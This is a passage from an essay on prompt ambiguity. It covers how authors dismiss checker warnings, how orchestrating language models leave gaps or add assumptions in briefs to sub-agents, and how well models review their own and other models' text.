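Anthropic's prompt improver rewrites prompts, and Anthropic recommends giving it feedback on poor outputs and examples of ideal ones. Feedback helps only with problems the author has already noticed, but examples can also convey requirements the author hasn't stated.

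The published results for these tools measure how well a model does a task with the new prompt. Maginative's *Anthropic Launches Tool to Help You Write Better Prompts for Claude* reports that Anthropic's tool raised accuracy on a classification task by 30% and made summaries meet their word count every time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer* uses 30 runs of a programming task to measure whether the programs run, how fast they are, how much memory they need and whether their answers are exact. These results don't measure how many of a prompt's defects the tool found, since a prompt can produce better results on average and still contain a serious gap.

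OpenAI's *Prompt optimizer* advises people to review every rewritten prompt by hand, because the rewrite may do worse than the original on some inputs. One version of the optimizer also learned from the prompt author's ratings and criticisms of outputs, which can express intentions missing from the prompt. OpenAI scheduled that version to shut down on 30 November 2026.

### Checking the checkers' own text

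People who study ambiguity sometimes check their own writing for it. Kiyavitskaya and colleagues say in a footnote that they made sure their paper contained no misplaced "only" outside its examples. They don't report how many they moved. The same paper lists the passive voice among the most common problems in the video shop's text, yet uses it freely. The passive matters less in a research paper than in a specification, but its use here shows that a check for one word misses other problems.

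In *Who's Afraid of the Big Bad Imprecision?*, Berry (2026) says his first draft discussed both tools in general and one imaginary tool, which made it hard to tell which of them "the tool" meant. He solved this by calling the imaginary one *t*. He doesn't say how many ambiguities there were or mention using a checker to find them.

One line in the instructions for OpenAI's checkers tells the format checker to "be a little bit more conservative in flagging format issues", without specifying more conservative than what. Presumably somebody added the line after seeing an earlier version flag too much, but the model had no access to that version. SREE would have flagged "more", which is on its list of vague words.

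Another instruction tells the contradiction checker to "say so" if it finds no contradictions. But the checker must return only a list of problems and a value that is true whenever the list isn't empty. A model that wrote "No contradictions found" in the list would be following the instruction but also reporting a problem. GPT-4.1's perfect score on the 20 prompts suggests it follows both lines as OpenAI intended, though another model might not.

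The hotel manager's rewritten prompt still produces 14 warnings when checked by hand against SREE's word lists, counting each word once per sentence and leaving out the plurals. Only "could" clearly deserves attention, because the prompt treats a complaint as urgent if "someone could be hurt", and a loose carpet could hurt someone. None of the warnings concerns the missing record of earlier alerts or the open staff-room door.

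### When the author judges the warnings

All these checkers leave the final decision to the user, who is often the author. The user must first decide whether there is a second reading at all, and authors are badly placed to judge that. As Kiyavitskaya and colleagues point out, the writer may be just as unaware of other readings as the reader. Tjong argues that the best way to resolve an ambiguity is to ask the author what they meant, which is right when the question is which of two readings to keep.

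In a presentation about SREE, Berry, Gacitua and colleagues (2012) assume that the user "quickly rejects" false warnings about "only". But the hotel manager would also quickly reject a correct warning. When the checker flags "only alert the duty manager to urgent ones", the manager reads the sentence with the stress on "urgent", finds it clear and moves on. The manager dismisses a real ambiguity because they already know what they meant, which is also why they missed it when writing.

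Suppose a prompt has 10 real gaps. A checker gives 60 warnings, of which 8 are real, and the author dismisses half of the real ones. With *G* gaps, recall *R* and a share *d* of real warnings that the author dismisses, the number of gaps that the author fixes is

*F = G × R × (1 − d) = 10 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 4*.

The checker found eight gaps, of which the author fixed four and dismissed the other four. At the same dismissal rate, a checker that found every gap would raise the number fixed only to five, while halving the dismissal rate would raise it to six.

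Because 52 of the 60 warnings are false, an author who rejected them all without reading them would be right 87% of the time, which makes dismissal tempting. The four of the eight real gaps that the author dismisses are probably the ones where the intended meaning seems most obvious, and the author is least likely to find those any other way.

Berry's paper defends tools with many false warnings. Let *λ* be the share of items in a text that are real defects, *R* the recall and *P* the precision. The share of the text that somebody has to review is then

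*s = λ × R / P*.

If the prompt in the example has 200 phrases, *λ* is 5%, and a tool with 80% recall and 13.3% precision flags 30% of the phrases for the author to review. Most of these warnings are false, but reviewing them is much less work than checking every phrase. In Berry's own example, 1% of the items are defects and the tool finds them all, so even at 5% precision the author reviews only a fifth of the text.

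Berry assumes that the task is critical and that someone would otherwise have to do it entirely by hand. He acknowledges that people who review warnings almost always dismiss some real defects, though he thinks the loss is slight. He is writing about reviewers in general. Authors reviewing their own text probably dismiss more, but the example's figure of one half is an assumption.

### A rule for handling warnings

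Authors can decide what their text should mean, but they need somebody else to judge what it could mean. For each warning, the author could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the second reading and a case in which the two readings lead to different actions. A model can draft both. If nobody can think of such a case, drop the warning.
2. Choose the action that the prompt should produce in that case.
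3. Give a fresh reader the prompt and the case, and ask what the model should do. Then describe the other action and ask whether the text would allow it too.
4. If the reader chooses or accepts the unwanted action, rewrite the sentence, however clear it seems.
5. Check the new sentence in the same way.

The second question in step 3 catches ambiguities that Davis's test with ten people can miss. For example, the engineers who thought only of the minimum water level might have accepted the average once they heard it. But people may agree too readily with a suggestion, which leads to unnecessary rewrites.

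Suppose three independent readers consider all 60 warnings, and each accepts a real ambiguity 60% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. At least one reader would then accept a real ambiguity 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³) and a false one 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). The author would rewrite about 15 passages, half of them unnecessarily, but would fix seven or eight gaps instead of four. Step 1 should remove many of the false warnings before anyone else sees them. If the readers are models, they should be different models.

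A few unnecessary rewrites are usually worth accepting. If a rewrite takes two minutes and a misreading would waste an hour, rewriting saves time on average whenever the chance of a misreading is above one in thirty. An author who sees only one reading would put that chance near zero, so it's better not to rely on the author's estimate. When a fix is as simple as moving "only", the author can make it without asking readers first. But rewrites can cause new problems, as the room numbers in the hotel's summary did, which is the reason for step 5.

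An author using a tool that rewrites prompts should ask for a list of problems before accepting any new text. The hotel manager would then learn that the night-time rule conflicts with the alerts, and could decide that a gas leak justifies waking someone.

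## Do language models miss gaps in the instructions they write themselves?

Language models now write many of the instructions that other language models follow. Typically, a main model called the orchestrator splits up a job and gives the parts to sub-agents, which are separate runs of the same model or a different one. A sub-agent usually sees only its brief, the instructions the orchestrator wrote for it.

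Suppose the hotel manager uses such a system. In the morning, the manager tells the orchestrator that a complaint is urgent if someone could be hurt or a guest cannot use or lock their room. An hour later the manager adds that any fault with the lift is urgent until Friday, because a guest on the fourth floor uses a wheelchair. In the afternoon, the orchestrator sends a sub-agent forty complaints with this brief:

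> Find the urgent complaints in the attached list. Return a table with the location and the problem. Use only the attached list, and do not contact staff or guests.

The brief leaves out both messages about "urgent", so the sub-agent has to fall back on the ordinary meaning of the word.

| Complaint | Manager's definition | Ordinary meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Smell of gas in room 9 | Urgent | Urgent |
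| Lift sometimes skips the fourth floor | Urgent | Probably not urgent |
| Guest in room 20 wants a refund by tonight | Not urgent | Probably urgent |

The orchestrator gets back a tidy table that includes the gas and the refund but not the lift. It delegated the job to avoid reading forty complaints, so nothing alerts it to the omission.

If the orchestrator checked its brief before sending it, it might miss the gap for either of two reasons. First, the morning's messages are still in its conversation and define "urgent", so the brief may seem clear, much as a human author's knowledge makes a sentence seem clear. Second, a model with the same training may have the same reading habits, and so may read the brief in the same way even if it never saw the conversation. Reviewing the brief in a new conversation with the same model removes the context but not the shared habits. Using a different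 model changes at least some of those habits too.

### Details that stay behind in the conversation

Developers noticed early that orchestrators write vague briefs. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives the example of "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. *SearchSwarm* (2026) reports that sub-agents given only a simple task instruction tend to search aimlessly or re-investigate facts the orchestrator has already confirmed.

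Anthropic concluded that a brief needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The hotel's brief has all four and still omits the definition of "urgent". The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) also recommends success criteria, which might have prompted the orchestrator to include the definition. Another option in the handbook is a "fork", a sub-agent that inherits the whole conversation. A fork would have the manager's messages, but also everything else in the conversation.

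These accounts don't show how often briefs omit something important. Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues (2026) measured this for one detail in *AppSci-Bench*, where seven models built AI agents for simulated businesses. In their harness, an orchestrator interviewed the customer and wrote instructions for a sub-agent that did the coding. The orchestrator's own instructions included the exact name of the field that would contain any attached document, "file_data". They also included a requirement to put relevant context in its briefs, but not a requirement to copy such names exactly.

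The orchestrator had the name but didn't pass it on in 29 of 292 builds. The name mattered only in the 126 builds with attachments, so the failure rate among those was 23%. In one build, Claude Opus 4.8 told the sub-agent that the document text "is whatever is in the input". The sub-agent guessed three other names, and the finished program never read the contracts it had to review.

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the name in 18 attachment builds each, while GPT-OSS-120B lost it in eight. Srivastava and colleagues also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each in its developer's own coding tool, where one agent reads the requirements and writes the code. None of the three failed to read an attachment there. The tools differ in other ways, but this comparison is good evidence that details go missing because one agent has to brief another. It doesn't show whether the orchestrators would have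 noticed the omission if asked to check their briefs, because nobody asked them to.

Models make similar mistakes even when they have all the information in a short list. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models on 110 small projects, each with two to six roles and 7 to 13 pieces of information. The models had to decide which pieces each role needed and, in a separate task, write each role's prompt. A response passed only if every role got exactly what it needed. The average pass rate was 17.2%, and the best model, GPT-5.5, reached 62.0%.

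Models left out the shared background 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the type of project and role. They also passed on tips about writing prompts, which were useful only to the orchestrator. Some put the instruction to read a file inside the file itself, where a sub-agent can't see it until it has opened the file. The pass rate is a harsh measure, since one misplaced piece fails the whole response. The researchers themselves decided what each role needed, and they didn't run the sub-agents, so they don't know how much harm the mistakes would have done.

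A model may correctly state what somebody else knows and still write as if that person knew more. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters in 480 scenes. Eleven open-weight models often used what other people had said even though their character couldn't understand or hear it. They did so 67 and 72 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, although most of them correctly stated what the character perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely made this mistake. The mistakes stopped when the models received only what the character had observed. The study tested role-play rather than instruction writing, but it is the closest parallel in models to the experiments on people who can't set aside what they know.

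A requirement can also reach the next agent in a weaker form. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) first confirmed that one agent had recognised a condition that had to be met before anyone acted, then varied how the next agent received it. A direct statement always preserved the condition, but summaries and plans repeatedly turned it into a caveat that the next agent could acknowledge and ignore. At the hotel, "Nobody may enter room 9 until an engineer has checked for gas" might become "Gas check in room 9 still pending".

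### Assumptions that the model adds

Mike Caulfield, who uses models to classify films, thinks the prompts models write suffer more from what they add than from what they leave out. In *I Finally Understand Why LLMs Suck at Writing Prompts*, he describes asking for films with an "old dark house" plot, in which people gather at an isolated property and a mystery emerges. His own short prompt worked, but a typical model-written version required that "the gathered people must confront, investigate, or solve" the mystery. That rules out dozens of films in which a detective arrives after the murder and the guests are only suspects.

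Caulfield's explanation is that a model has to make a broad request more specific before it can carry it out, for instance by choosing search terms. If it does the job itself, it can drop an assumption that turns out to be wrong. If it writes a prompt for another model, it includes the same assumptions as requirements, and the other model can't tell them apart from what the user asked for. This is a hypothesis based on one person's project, and Caulfield didn't measure how many old-dark-house films each prompt found.

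Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, provide some controlled evidence that language models miss gaps in the instructions they write. They asked four models for facts such as the release years of listed books. In one condition, a single agent searched the web. In others, an orchestrator could send each item to a sub-agent running the same model, which searched in a separate conversation. The book requests apparently listed titles without identifying them as books, and orchestrators often filled in the missing detail.

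Adding the type of work to a brief did little harm for books published before the models' training ended. When GPT-5 had to delegate and added the type, it was right 93% of the time for these books but only 6% of the time for newer ones. For example, it turned a question about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, into a request for the release year of a song with the same title, and the sub-agent correctly gave the song's year, 2015. GPT-5's accuracy on the new books was 91% when it worked alone but 60% when it had to delegate.

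In another case, GPT-5 asked a sub-agent for the year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a novel. The sub-agent found the novel three times in its search results but still guessed 1913. A recipient can therefore follow a wrong assumption even when it has evidence against it. *Handoff Debt* (2026) similarly reports that coding agents taking over unfinished work sometimes follow their predecessor's interpretation without rechecking the code.

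Models can still improve prompts. Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models, when given a prompt and a description of how an agent was failing, could work out why. It also had an agent try a faulty tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, which cut the time later agents needed by 40%. In both cases the model could work from an observed failure, whereas the orchestrators in *Lost in Delegation* were guessing about books they didn't recognise.

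### Correcting one's own answers

Most research on whether models notice their own mistakes concerns wrong answers, not gaps in instructions. The best-known test is by Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, who placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. For example, the user or the model says that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model then continues. If *A* is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right answer, the blind spot is

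*B = 1 − A(own error) / A(user's error)*.

Tsui measures a model's blind spot as the percentage by which its recovery rate falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3%, so they could often correct the error but didn't start to. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Further training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced it by 76%.

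Tsui planted these errors, and a model may find it harder to spot its own. Tsui also took errors that models had made and missed, and presented them as someone else's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest, but the results would look much the same if the habits that led them to make the errors also affected their review.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, tested whether the label on a mistake affects how often models point it out. They put a wrong claim among a model's own thoughts, then presented an identical copy as a user's message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, at least one new label made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Models that already caught most errors gained little. The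 other models had often worked out the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so relabelling barely improved their final answers.

Warning a model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors didn't help. In one set of arithmetic problems, the model pointed out 3.3% of the errors when it got the warning, 16.7% when told to audit its reasoning, and 70% when the claim was relabelled as a memory.

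Other papers look for the cause. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of how an error spreads through a model's later calculations. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) separates detecting an error from locating and correcting it, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder for them to fix.

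These experiments are only indirect evidence about briefs. A model can check 1 + 1 by adding again, but it can learn that the hotel's lift is urgent until Friday only from the manager's message.

### The same text in a new conversation

Moving a text to a new conversation removes the background and makes the text look like somebody else's. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. The table gives recall, precision and F1, which combines the two.

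| Review | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation, text only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same conversation, one review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New conversation, text and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new conversation clearly beat only one of the three alternatives, a second review in the same conversation. Song first reported an advantage over all three, but withdrew two of those claims after excluding a run with unreliable records and averaging over the remaining runs.

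A review in a new conversation was no better than a single review in the same conversation at finding the errors most like intent gaps. It found 19% of the cases of missing functionality, compared with 20%, and 13% of the failures to allow for the circumstances of use, compared with 18%. These differences are small, and Song didn't test them. Still, they don't support the idea that a new conversation is enough to make a model notice what a text leaves out.

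### Asking a different model

If shared habits matter, two reviews by the same model should overlap more in the errors they find than reviews by two different models. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), GPT-5.4 and two Gemini 2.5 models reviewed the same 30 texts. The errors found overlapped by 52.2% between separate reviews by the same model and by 37% to 46% between reviews by different models. Together, one review by Claude in a new conversation and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%.

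GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer, since the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 did. The weakest outside model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was no better than Claude reviewing its own work, so a different model is not always a useful second reader.

Other studies of answers also suggest that models share habits. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family, and that a reviewer is more likely to accept a wrong solution when the solver's answers resemble its own. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), choosing the answer that different models agreed on worked better on seven benchmarks than having one model judge its own candidates.

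Models from different developers can still interpret ambiguous wording the same way. *Not What You Meant* (2026) is closer to the problem of instructions because it includes 120 logic questions that don't specify how to interpret negation. Open models varied in their answers, but Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answers in every group of questions, so comparing those two models' answers would not have exposed the ambiguity.

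None of these experiments compares reviews done in the same conversation, in a new one and by another model, using briefs with known omissions. That would be the most direct way to separate the effects of context from those of the model's habits. Meanwhile, the hotel's system can use the difference in information between the orchestrator and a reviewer. The orchestrator has the manager's definition of "urgent" but may not notice that the brief lacks it. A reviewer in a new conversation can't supply the definition, and may not notice that anything is missing, because "urgent" is an ordinary word.

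But the reviewer can apply the brief to five or six complaints and give a reason for each decision, which the orchestrator then compares with the manager's messages. If the reviewer calls the refund urgent and the lift a minor nuisance, the orchestrator can look for the cause of that contradiction and copy the manager's definition into the brief before the sub-agent reads all forty complaints.
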